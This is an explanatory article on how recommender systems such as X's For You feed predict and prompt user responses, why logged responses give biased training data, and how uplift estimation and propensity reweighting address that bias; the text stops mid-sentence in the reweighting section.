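# Prompting predictions in recommender systems: why users' responses become training data while the system never learns whether it was right

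## How a feed predicts a response and then prompts it

A recommender system is software that chooses items for a person from a collection too large to look through, such as videos on YouTube, products on Amazon or posts in a social media feed. Most large recommenders use a model, a mathematical function fitted to records of past behaviour, to predict how likely the person is to click on, watch, like or buy each item. They then show the items with the best predictions. The system records what the person does next, and engineers use the updated records to fit the next version of the model.

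A recommender system's prediction can help cause the response it predicts. For example, a video service might estimate an 8 per cent chance that a woman will watch a cookery video if it appears on her home screen. That is higher than its estimate for any other video, so the service puts the cookery video at the top of the screen, and she watches it. She might never have come across it otherwise. By contrast, a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain may lead people to take umbrellas, but it doesn't affect whether it rains, and by evening anyone can compare the forecast with the weather.

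A prediction like this can be called a "prompting prediction", though the term is not an established one. It is a prediction of a person's response that leads the system to show the person something, and so affects that response. The "if" in the example makes the estimate conditional. The service estimated P(watch | shown), the probability that she watches given that the video appears, and then made the condition true by showing it. The 8 per cent does not cover what she would have done with a different screen, or with none.

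### One request to the "For You" feed

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind "For You", its app's default feed, which makes the feed unusually well documented. The README, or introductory document, for the version released on 15 May 2026 describes the feed's stages (X, 2026).

When a user opens the app, the system loads the user's recent likes, replies and shares, along with the list of accounts they follow. Candidate retrieval then cuts an enormous stock of posts down to a number that a slower model, which needs more computation, can handle. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix, the system's machine-learning part, finds posts by strangers using two neural networks. One network turns the user's history into a list of numbers *u*, the other turns each post into a list *v* of the same length, and the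 system keeps the posts with the largest dot product u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

The remaining candidates go to the second half of Phoenix, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It takes in the user's history and the candidate posts. For each post, it outputs separate probabilities that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it, follow its author, press "not interested", block the author, report the post, and so on. X built the network so that a post's probabilities do not depend on which other candidates are in the batch, which makes them reusable. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026, the system stores up to 750 scored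 posts for three minutes, so a user who refreshes quickly may get a second feed from the same predictions.

The system then combines each post's probabilities into one number, the ranking score, and sorts the posts by it. In *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the ranking narrows a few thousand candidates to 50, and 35 of those reach the feed. The ranking keeps 15 extra because a final check for spam, violence and similar material may remove some posts afterward.

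An impression occurs each time the system shows an item to a user. The user's response is whatever they do next, including scrolling past.

### The ranking score

The score is a weighted sum:

S = w₁·P(like) + w₂·P(reply) + w₃·P(repost) + …

The model produces the probabilities, and people at the company choose the weights *w*, which set how much each kind of response counts. An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. Post A is a photograph of a restored tram, which many people would like but few would reply to. Post B is a complaint about cyclists. The weight on a like stays at 0.5 throughout.

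| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a reply has weight 1 | Score if a reply has weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (tram) | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.080 |
| Post B (cyclists) | 0.03 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.115 |

The tram comes first with a reply weight of 1, but the cyclists come first with a reply weight of 5. The order flips at a weight of about 2.8, where 0.06 + 0.004w equals 0.015 + 0.020w. The user, the posts and the model's predictions are the same in both columns.

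The weights of 0.5 and 5 are the ones X itself published on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report in the Russian trade press, lists the main values, and they match the table that the agency Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, took from the same release:

| Response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
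| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

After the release, many users divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov recounts that X's engineers added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. The weights multiply the probability that this viewer will report or like the post, not the number of reports and likes it has already received. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like, so at those averages the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

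The weights reflect both how much the company values each action and how often the action occurs. Foreground Digital and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* both point to an explanation in the code itself: a rare action with a modest weight would hardly move the score, so the weights compensate for rarity. S would be the expected value of the user's response, meaning probability times worth, only if the weights measured value alone. The published figures give no way to separate value from rarity, so although a copied link has forty times the weight of a like, it may not be worth forty times as much to the company.

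The number of responses the model predicts is less certain than the weights. X's README for May lists 15. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty in the August code, including estimates of quantities such as seconds of viewing. That count is the most recent, but it is best treated as rough, because its author used an AI tool to help work through the code and Foreground Digital's table for the same release has only twenty weights.

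The sum is also not quite the last word on the order. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several adjustments that follow it:

- The system multiplies the score of a post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75. Replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow get the same discount.
- When several posts by one author compete, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent, and so on down towards a floor of 25 per cent. The multiplier for the post after *k* earlier ones is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ.
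- One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers may get a lift to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place.
- A final step trades some score for variety, so that the feed does not fill with near-identical posts.

These details alone can decide which post ranks higher. If we give post B, the complaint about cyclists, an invented 1 in 10,000 chance of being reported, its score falls from 0.115 to about 0.092. If it also comes from a stranger, the discount lowers its score to 0.069, below the tram photograph's 0.080. X also adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when author and viewer follow each other. If that were true of the tram photograph's author and the viewer, its score would rise to 0.14. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, connected a boost of this kind with an effort to reduce "ragebait", according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes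 ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026).

### What X has published and what outsiders still lack

Twitter first released recommendation code in 2023, and that release included weights. According to Partridge (2026), in *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026*, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. In August 2026 a like still had a weight of 0.5, but a reply had only 5, so a reply had gone from 27 times the weight of a like to 10 times. Platforms often adjust their ranking formulas, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted of the 2023 release. Twitter had already changed the file once before that analysis appeared, so any table of weights describes the formula only at one point in time.

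X first released the code for its present, transformer-based system on 20 January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that Musk had promised it ten days earlier, with a new release to follow every four weeks. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called the code "redacted" and said that nobody could use it for an audit. X had left out the weights, citing security. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, since a model that learns from a biased record may reproduce the bias whatever the rest of the code does. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, had the code but not the trained model it is meant to run. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* similarly concluded that outsiders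 could now understand the architecture but could not check whether the system favours particular political content.

According to Partridge, X's 2023 system already used a neural network of about 48 million parameters to predict each user's responses, then multiplied the predictions by weights to score posts. X has since replaced that network with a transformer, but it still multiplies the predictions by weights to get a score. Lazzaroni therefore overstated the change in telling Engadget that the older system ranked posts by actual counts of likes and shares, and that only the new one ranks them by predicted responses.

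Later releases closed some of the gaps. In May X added a small trained version of Phoenix that anyone can run. The August release added the weights, the filtering rules and the code that trains Phoenix, with synthetic data to try it on. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people outside the company could now run the ranker and the scoring themselves (quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*). Partridge dates further additions to September. He also says that X has published no table of weights for the 2026 system, but he is probably mistaken. Foreground Digital cites the line of the file that contains the copy-link weight, and Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* also reports that the release includes the weighting parameters.

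Other parts remain private. Business Standard reports that X withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, on the ground that spammers would exploit them. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the repository, reports that it also lacks the parameters of the live Phoenix model and the code that assembles a user's history of actions. An outsider who had the probabilities for a post could now calculate its weighted sum by hand, but getting those probabilities for a real person and a real post would require the live model and that person's history, and X has released neither. Foroughifar's question about the training data also remains open, because synthetic data show how the training code runs but not what X's users did.

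### How responses become training data

For each impression, a recommender logs the user, the item, the circumstances and the response. Engineers turn the log into training examples by attaching labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give. For likes, the label is 1 if the user liked the item after seeing it and 0 if not. An item the user scrolled past therefore usually serves as a negative example for likes, replies, reposts and every other action the user did not take.

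A standard training method penalises the model, for each impression with label *y* and predicted probability *p*, by the amount

−[y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)].

Suppose the log holds 1,000 impressions with the same model inputs, and 30 of them led to a like. If the model gives each one a probability p of a like, the total penalty is −30·log p − 970·log(1 − p). This is smallest where 30/p = 970/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.03. Training thus pushes each estimate towards the frequency of the response among similar impressions in the log. A post that was never shown to anyone has no row in the log, and so no label. In a request of the size that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes, about 99 of every 100 candidates are not shown.

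X applies a similar restriction to complaints. Antipov writes that a block or report affects ranking only if the post reached the user through the home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should not have the same effect on recommendations. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports might still have an effect through moderation or other systems outside the scoring formula.

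A zero in the log is hard to interpret, because the user may have disliked the post, missed it, or enjoyed it without pressing anything. Viewing time helps to tell these cases apart, and X predicts it too, with a weight of 0.004 per second. Ten predicted seconds add 0.04 to the score, as much as an 8 per cent chance of a like. In October 2026 Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts how long a user will look at a post, and a retrieval model whose training favours posts that people read to the end, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. A user who reads a whole post and moves on without liking it provides a positive example for such a retrieval model but a negative one for the prediction of likes. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out that X has not disclosed how much influence the new models have relative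 to the older signals. Reading time also does not measure accuracy or usefulness, since an infuriating claim can hold a reader's attention as well as a good explanation can.

The contents of the log depend on the logging policy, the rule that decided what to show while the log was accumulating. At X this rule is the whole pipeline: the retrieval networks, the filters, the transformer, the weights, the discount for strangers and the lift for small accounts. A change to any of them changes the next log. If X raised the reply weight from 1 to 5, posts like the complaint about cyclists would move up and collect more impressions, and posts like the tram photograph would collect fewer. The engineers would then train the next model on a log with more arguments in it, even though users' tastes hadn't changed.

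Recommendations can be self-fulfilling for this reason. Suppose 5 per cent of viewers would like each of two new videos, but the model predicts 6 per cent for the first and 4 per cent for the second. The system has room for only one, so it shows the first. That video gets 10,000 impressions and 500 likes while the second gets neither, and anyone who compares the totals will think the model chose the better video. Retraining corrects the first estimate to 5 per cent, which is still higher than the second video's 4 per cent, so the system keeps showing the first video.

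Feeds are one example of performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcome it concerns. The change can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. A bank that expects a borrower to default and charges a higher interest rate makes default more likely, whereas a navigation app that forecasts a traffic jam may send enough drivers down other roads to prevent it.

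## What the system cannot observe, and three meanings of "right"

The woman in the earlier example watched a cookery video after the service put it at the top of her home screen. Whether the recommendation made any difference depends on something else: would she have watched the same video that evening if the service had left it off the screen? Statisticians call the two possible results potential outcomes. Write Y(shown) for her response if the service shows the video and Y(not shown) for her response if it doesn't, with 1 for watching and 0 for not watching. The effect of the recommendation on her is the difference:

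τ = Y(shown) − Y(not shown)

The effect is 1 if she watches only because the video appeared, and 0 if its appearance makes no difference. It can also be −1, if the recommendation puts her off a video she would otherwise have found and watched. Sato (2021), in *Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations*, writes the response that a company actually records as

Y = Z·Y(shown) + (1 − Z)·Y(not shown),

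where Z is 1 if the system recommended the item and 0 if it didn't. One of the two terms is always zero, whatever the user does. The woman watched, so Y(shown) was 1, but Y(not shown) never reaches the log. More detailed logging would not help, because the evening on which the service left the video out did not happen. Nor would it help to leave the video out tomorrow, since by then she has already seen it.

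Doctors have the same problem, because they see how a patient they admit fares in hospital but not how that patient would have fared at home. Joachims, London and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendations as treatments*, use this comparison to argue that recommending is primarily a way of acting, and that engineers should judge a recommender by the results of its actions instead of by its predictions alone.

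Y(not shown) also has to be defined against a particular alternative, usually whatever the system would have shown in the item's place. If the service drops the cookery video, the woman's behaviour may depend on what replaces it. She is less likely to look for a recipe if the replacement is a film she has waited months to see.

### Three gaps in the record

The log lacks Y(shown) for every item the system did not show. The cookery video may have been a worse choice than a documentary the model ranked fortieth, but the log has no response to the documentary. A company can collect responses to a given item by showing it to some people, but it can't show every item to every person.

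The log lacks Y(not shown) for the items the system did show. A company can't recover this value for the woman herself. It can only withhold the video from other people like her, preferably at random, and see how many find it anyway. The resulting average may be a good estimate for her, but it doesn't show what she would have done.

The log also doesn't record whether the response was good for the user. This would be true even if the company had both potential outcomes for every person and every item, because those outcomes record only whether the person would watch. The woman may have learned to make a good risotto, or she may have lost an hour she meant to spend asleep. She can know and report this, unlike Y(not shown), but the company has to ask her, and her answer may be inaccurate.

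So it is too strong to say that a recommender "never learns whether it was right". If the model predicts an 8 per cent chance of a view for each of 10,000 impressions and about 800 lead to one, its predictions were right in the ordinary sense. If only 300 do, the predictions were too high, and retraining will lower them. A single view is weak evidence, since an event with an 8 per cent chance will sometimes happen, but thousands of impressions are enough to test the predicted probabilities.

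The same 800 views do not show whether the recommendations were right in the sense of causing people to watch, because 700 of those viewers may have been about to search for the video anyway. They also do not show whether the video was the right one to recommend. That depends on how people would have responded to the alternatives and on what watching the video was worth to them.

### Three items and three different winners

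An invented example shows how much these meanings can differ. A service has one free slot and three candidates: the next episode of the user's favourite series, a clip of two celebrities quarrelling, and a cooking lesson. The figures are averages over similar users.

| | Watch if shown | Watch if not shown | Watchers who later call it worthwhile | Uplift | Worthwhile uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
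| Favourite series | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.040 |
| Quarrel clip | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.084 |
| Cooking lesson | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.144 |

A system that ranks by predicted response picks the series, because 40 per cent of people watch it when it appears, though most of them would have watched it anyway. Uplift is the probability of a response if the system shows the item, minus the probability if it doesn't. The quarrel clip has the highest uplift, at 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28, but only three in ten of its viewers think afterwards that it was worth their time. Multiplying uplift by the share of satisfied viewers gives the extra viewing that people later endorse, which is highest for the cooking lesson, at 0.18 × 0.80 = 0.144.

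The multiplication assumes that people who watch because of the prompt are as likely to be satisfied with an item as its other viewers. This may be false, since someone who needed a prompt to watch the series may care less for it than someone who was going to watch anyway. Even without the assumption, the lesson has the largest worthwhile uplift in this example, as long as showing an item never stops anyone from watching it. Of every 100 people who see the lesson on their screens, 20 watch and 16 of those are satisfied. At most two of the satisfied viewers would have watched without the prompt, so the worthwhile uplift is between 0.14 and 0.16. The same reasoning gives 0.07 to 0.09 for the clip and 0 to 0.05 for the series.

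An ordinary log supplies only the first column of figures. The second requires withholding the items from some people, and the third requires asking viewers what they thought.

### How many clicks would have happened anyway

The gap between response and uplift can be large. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) studied it on Amazon without a randomised experiment. The paper used the browsing histories of 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their data. The records covered 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million products between September 2013 and May 2014, and codes in the web addresses showed whether a visitor had come from a search, a recommendation or somewhere else.

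About 30 per cent of the product visits came through recommendations. But someone who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat may have wanted a hat all along. Sharma and colleagues call this a "convenience click", since the recommendation only made the hat easier to reach. They wanted to separate such clicks from causal ones, where the person would not have visited the product without the recommendation.

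Their method relied on sudden jumps in a product's traffic. If thousands of people rush to one book's page while interest in the book recommended beside it stays level, the additional clicks on the recommendation are hard to explain by a rise in demand for the second book. With invented numbers, the calculation runs like this:

1. A product normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of those visitors click through to a recommended product.
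2. One day it gets 600 visits and 27 click-throughs. The 500 extra visits brought 15 extra clicks, so the causal click rate is 15/500, or 3 per cent.
3. At that rate, the usual 100 visits should produce 3 causal clicks. The log has 12, so at most a quarter of them are causal.

Sharma and colleagues counted a jump only if a day's traffic was at least five times the product's median, five times the previous day's and five times the previous week's average. They found 4,774 such jumps. They then dropped the cases in which direct visits to a recommended product had fluctuated too much, because some events raise interest in several products at once. When the writer George Saunders appeared on a television show to promote one book, viewers may well have looked for his others.

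The estimated causal click rate was about 3 per cent, which means that at least 75 per cent of the recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway. If the estimate holds for all recommendation traffic, recommendations caused roughly 8 per cent of product visits instead of 30 per cent. Sharma and colleagues note that this fits a randomised experiment by Belluf and colleagues on a Latin American shopping site in 2012, where recommendations raised page views per user by 5 to 9 per cent.

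The 75 per cent figure should not be applied to feeds, or even to all of Amazon. It covers only one type of recommendation, "Customers who bought this also bought", which was not personalised. Products with traffic jumps were more popular than average, e-books were over-represented among them, and their visitors had unusually focused interests. The filter may also have lowered the estimate of causal clicks, because products with very steady direct traffic tend to be ones that few people want. With the filter at its loosest, the causal click rate was about 4 per cent, so the choice of filter affects the estimate but does not overturn the finding. However, the method measures the effect of one product's recommendations while all the others stay in place. If Amazon removed every recommendation, shoppers would probably search harder, which would make the causal share smaller than the estimate.

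Convenience clicks also have value. Someone who finds her hat in one click instead of five saves some time, but uplift doesn't measure that benefit. For the same reason, a service that removed the favourite series from the home screen because its uplift was only 0.05 would annoy many people. Uplift is the right measure of how much extra activity a recommendation causes, but people also use recommenders as shortcuts to things they already want.

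### Recommending by uplift

Researchers have built recommenders around uplift for several years. *Uplift-based Evaluation and Optimization of Recommenders* (Sato, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a customer who buys every item a system recommends. The system's precision, the share of recommended items that the customer buys, is 100 per cent. But if the customer would have bought the same items anyway, the recommendations achieved nothing. The survey *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) describes this research as a reaction to systems that recommend the items users are most likely to interact with.

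Sato's comparison of ranking methods shows that the best system can differ between the two goals. Since no real log contains both potential outcomes, he generated both in partly artificial data based on retail purchases and film ratings. Each method recommended ten items per user.

| Data and method | Average response to recommended items | Average causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, method designed for causal effect | 0.136 | 0.051 |
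| Retail, standard ranking method | 0.187 | 0.030 |
| Films, method designed for uplift | 0.285 | 0.280 |
| Films, standard neighbourhood method | 0.308 | −0.186 |

In both cases, the standard methods got more responses but had smaller effects. For films, the neighbourhood method, which recommends what similar users chose, even had a negative effect, meaning that the simulated users would have interacted with its items more often without the recommendations. A company that looked only at responses to recommended items would have picked the system that was worse by the causal measure. How much the two measures differ depends on how Sato generated the data, so the table shows that they can rank systems differently, but not how often they do.

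Industrial work has since moved to live systems. At Spotify, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, used a "holdback", a small random group of users from whom the company withholds recommendations. They extended an existing neural network to estimate, for each user and piece of content, the probability of a stream with a recommendation and the probability of a stream without one. Subtracting the second estimate from the first would not give the uplift, because the two cover different periods. Spotify credits a recommendation with a stream only if the user plays the content within minutes or hours, whereas it counts the holdback group's streams over two days, since people take longer to find things by themselves.

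Vlontzos and colleagues therefore used two thresholds. The system shows a recommendation only if the chance of a stream is high enough with the recommendation and low enough without it. In the invented example, a rule like this could exclude the favourite series, which 35 per cent of people would watch anyway, and keep the clip and the lesson.

In a two-week test on millions of users, the rule cut recommendation impressions by 7.1 per cent. Listening to recommended content changed by −0.37 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.86 to +0.21, so the data are compatible with no loss or a small one. This is good evidence that the removed impressions contributed little.

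The paper also infers that the other 93 per cent of impressions were incremental, meaning that they reached people who would not have found the content otherwise, but this doesn't follow. The engineers set the thresholds partly to meet a target for fewer impressions, and a stricter threshold would have removed more. An impression that nobody acts on causes no listening, yet it could easily be among the 93 per cent. The figure also doesn't contradict the Amazon study, which measured a share of clicks, not of impressions.

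LinkedIn has tried something similar for marketing in its feed. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates each member's response with and without a promotion, tries options it is uncertain about, and allocates promotions under limits on how many each member may receive. In a live test, it raised the company's main measure of long-term value by 7.20 per cent (p = 0.041, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 25). The test covered the whole system, so the gain may come as much from the allocation or the experimentation as from the uplift estimates.

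Estimates of this kind depend on two assumptions when the data do not come from a random trial. The first is that no hidden factor influenced both who got the promotion and how they responded. The second is that every type of member had some chance of getting it and some chance of not getting it. If LinkedIn had always sent a promotion to recruiters, for example, it could not learn from its records how recruiters behave without one.

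Uplift also changes what a system learns when it experiments. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) gives a medical example. An ordinary bandit, a program that learns by trying options and keeping those that do well, might keep choosing a treatment because patients who get it tend to recover. An uplift bandit would choose it only for patients who recover because of it.

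None of these methods measures whether a recommendation benefited the user. Spotify counts streams, and LinkedIn measures value to LinkedIn. A video service that ranked by uplift in viewing would show the quarrel clip, because recommending it adds more viewing than recommending any other item, even though most of its viewers regret watching it. Ranking by uplift instead of predicted response can therefore make a feed worse for its users, if provocative items are the ones people would rarely seek out but can't resist when they appear.

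### Why a true prediction can still be faulty

Philosophers have approached the same problem through the self-fulfilling prophecy. King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that comes true because of how someone used it. Someone must treat the prediction as credible and act on it, and the action must affect something that responds to that action. One of their examples of using a prediction is a computer that displays an advertisement because it predicts that a consumer will be interested.

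King and Mertens distinguish two kinds of self-fulfilling prophecy. In a "transformative" prophecy, the outcome would not have happened without the prediction. In an "operative" one, the prediction causes the outcome, but something else would have caused it otherwise. In potential-outcomes notation, Y is 1 if the viewer watches and 0 if not. A viewer who watches the quarrel clip only because it appeared has Y(shown) = 1 and Y(not shown) = 0, so the prophecy is transformative. A viewer who reaches the favourite series through the home screen, but would otherwise have searched for it, has 1 for both. That prophecy is operative, but the log entry is the same as for the transformative one.

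King and Mertens argue that a prediction that comes true can hide mistakes, which they call "errors without error signals". They imagine two police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high. Neither knows that a software bug has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots. The officers record more crime there because there are more of them, so after a month the forecasts look accurate and she trusts them more. The other captain uses the same forecasts only to share out the difficult shifts fairly, without changing how many officers patrol each area. Her crime figures don't match the forecasts, so she starts asking questions and finds out that the forecasts are bad.

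A recommender is better protected than the first captain in one respect, because its log can expose estimates that are too high. Showing people a post lets them like it but doesn't make them do so. If a bug scrambled a feed's scores, posts with a predicted like rate of 12 per cent would be liked far less often than that, and the log would show the error. Estimates that are too low can go uncorrected because the system may never show the item, as happened with the second new video in the earlier example.

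King and Mertens describe a medical case with this structure. Doctors predict from a test that a comatose patient will do badly, withdraw life support, and the patient dies. If the test was wrong, nobody will discover it from that patient. They argue that many such cases without a visible error are no evidence that the test is good, because an error could not have been seen. Likewise, the absence of recorded errors among the videos a recommender did not show is no evidence that it was right to leave them out.

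King and Mertens's account fits recommenders less well on the question of intention. They hold that self-fulfilling prophecies usually arise from a "process mistake", in which people treat something as independent of their actions when it isn't. The police captain thinks she is responding to crime rates, not raising them. A feed's engineers know that they influence responses, because they choose posts in order to get them and the model explicitly estimates the response given that the post appears. They may still make a mistake later, if they read the resulting views as evidence of what people wanted before the feed intervened. King and Mertens call it a retrospective process mistake when someone uses results that earlier predictions helped to produce as if they were independent evidence.

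Medicine also shows that such mistakes can do serious harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can lead doctors to withhold an effective treatment from patients with a poor forecast, make those patients worse off, and still rank patients by risk at least as well as before. "Accurate" in the title refers only to this ranking. The predicted probabilities would no longer match the outcomes, so a hospital that also checked them might notice the change.

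### Predicting both outcomes

In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin (2025) propose a remedy for public services, which is to predict both potential outcomes instead of the one likely to occur. They argue that the usual kind of prediction is ambiguous when someone has to act on it. "This patient is at low risk" might mean that the risk is low whatever the doctor does, or that it is low provided the doctor treats the patient as usual.

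A study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh illustrates the danger. A model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma because hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to admit, they would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk. Estimating each patient's risk without admission would have avoided the problem.

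A second advantage is that people who disagree about goals can use the same numbers. Zezulka and Genin describe officials who must decide which unemployed people get a place on a training course. Some want to help the people with the worst prospects, and others want to help those who would benefit most from training. The officials can't tell from a single risk score whether these aims conflict, but they can tell from estimates of each person's prospects with and without training. In Swiss data, the courses tended to help high-risk workers most, so the two aims largely coincided.

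The proposal needs some adjustment for recommenders. A feed's model already predicts the response if the system shows the item, whereas the pneumonia model's estimate mixes treated and untreated cases. The feed's model lacks the probability of the response without the prompt. With both probabilities, a manager who wants more viewing and a manager who wants less wasted effort could at least base their arguments on the same numbers. They would still need something like the "worthwhile" column to argue about what was good for viewers, because the proposal covers only the outcomes someone has chosen to measure.

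Zezulka and Genin also assume that announcing the two predictions doesn't change the potential outcomes. A doctor who hears that a patient will do well in hospital might take less care, and then the forecast for hospital treatment would be wrong. The assumption is reasonable for a single impression on a feed, since users don't see the scores. It is less safe over months, because what the system shows may change what a person wants, and so change both potential outcomes.

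Nobody can check both predictions in a pair against one person's behaviour, since each person either gets the recommendation or doesn't, but the predictions can be checked across groups. Among people whom Spotify's model gave a 35 per cent chance of playing an album without a recommendation, about 35 in 100 of those in the holdback group should have played it. Vlontzos and colleagues report that these predictions were generally accurate, with small errors among the highest probabilities, where they had less data. They could run this check because Spotify had withheld recommendations at random. In an ordinary log, the people who did not see an item are mostly those the model predicted would respond poorly, so their behaviour is an unreliable guide to what everyone else would have done without it.

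## Selection bias in the log and correction by reweighting

Suppose 1,000 people use a video service, and 200 of them are fans of a certain comedian. If her new special appeared on everyone's home screen, half of the fans would watch it, and so would a tenth of the other 800. That makes 180 viewers, an average watch rate of 0.18. But the service can tell who the fans are. It shows the special to each fan with a propensity of 0.9, meaning a 90 per cent chance, and to everyone else with a propensity of 0.1. On average, the log then looks like this:

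| | Users | Saw the special on screen | Watched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 200 | 180 | 90 |
| Others | 800 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 | 98 |

Dividing watches by impressions gives 98/260, or 0.377, which is more than twice the true average. Every entry in the log is accurate, but the average is too high because fans make up 20 per cent of the users and 69 per cent of the impressions. A larger log would not help, because a service with ten million users and the same rule would also get 0.377.

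This is selection bias, the error that occurs when the logged cases are not a random sample of the cases of interest. Statisticians call the 740 absent responses "missing not at random" because the people least likely to watch are also the least likely to be in the log. If the service had chosen 260 people at random, the other responses would be "missing completely at random", and the log would average about 0.18.

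The figure of 0.377 correctly measures how often people watched the special after the service showed it to them, but it would mislead a manager deciding whether to put the special on every home screen.

### How choices, position and popularity distort the log

In the comedian example, the system's own choices cause the bias. Users cause a similar bias when they choose what to watch or rate. They seldom watch films they expect to hate, so few low ratings are recorded. In *Recommendations as Treatments: Debiasing Learning and Evaluation*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) measured how far this bias can mislead an engineer who is comparing two systems. They took real film ratings and used a model to fill in the missing ones, which gave them a complete table for 944 users and 1,683 films. They then revealed about 5 per cent of the table. Ratings of four or five stars were the most likely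 to be revealed, and each star below four divided that chance by four.

Two of the systems in the comparison made the same number of mistakes. One predicted five stars for films the user would give one star, while the other predicted five for films the user would give four, which is a much smaller error.

| Mistakes | True average error, in stars | Average error in the revealed ratings |
|---|---|---|
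| One-star films predicted as five | 0.102 | 0.011 |
| Four-star films predicted as five | 0.026 | 0.173 |

The revealed ratings rank the two systems in the wrong order. Few of them are one-star ratings, so most of the first system's mistakes are missing, and many are four-star ratings, so the second system's mistakes are overrepresented.

Position on the screen distorts the log even after the system has shown an item, because people look at the top of a list more than the bottom. Research on search engines usually describes this with a simple model:

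P(click) = P(examined) × P(relevant)

An item's relevance here is the probability that a user who looks at it will click on it. Suppose users look at the top result 90 per cent of the time and the fifth result 30 per cent of the time. A top result with a relevance of 0.2 gets clicks on 18 per cent of its impressions, while a fifth result with a relevance of 0.4 gets clicks on 12 per cent. A system trained on the raw clicks will rank the less relevant result higher. Dividing each click rate by the probability that users look at the result recovers the relevances of 0.2 and 0.4.

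The log does not record how often people examine each position, but engineers can estimate this if the same item has appeared in different positions. Suppose a page gets clicks 18 per cent of the time at the top and 6 per cent in fifth place. Its relevance is the same in both, so people must examine fifth place a third as often. This method fails if every item always stays in the same position. If item A is always first with a click rate of 20 per cent and item B is always second with 10 per cent, B may be half as relevant, or people may examine second place half as often.

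The model assumes that whether a user examines a result depends only on its position, and that the result's relevance does not depend on position. Both assumptions are doubtful. Users may click on a top result because they trust the search engine to put good results first, and a large picture can draw attention away from its neighbours. *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) points out that methods based on position ignore features such as an item's height on the screen and whether it is a video or an advertisement. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) adds that these methods implicitly treat every click as coming from an "average" user. Someone who reads every result would need a different correction from someone who stops after the second.

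Popularity also biases the log, because a system that favours popular items collects most of its data about them. In an example from Joachims and colleagues, a streaming service mostly recommends superhero films, and its log then makes any new system that favours superhero films look good. A viewer who loves Scandinavian thrillers may well accept a superhero film, which the log records as a success, but the log contains little sign that she would have preferred *Midsommar*, a horror film set in Sweden.

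In an invented example with 1,000 impressions for viewers like her, the service showed the superhero film 900 times and got 180 watches. It showed *Midsommar* 100 times and got 40. The superhero film has more than four times as many watches, but viewers accepted it only 20 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for *Midsommar*. Comparing rates instead of totals solves the problem here because all the viewers are alike, but it does not solve the comedian's problem, since her 0.377 is already a rate.

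### Dividing each response by its propensity

The usual correction is to count each response as many times as it takes to stand for the similar people whose responses are missing. In the comedian example, each non-fan had a 1 in 10 chance of seeing the special, so each watch by a non-fan counts ten times. Each watch by a fan counts 1/0.9 times, or about 1.11. The estimate of the average watch rate is then

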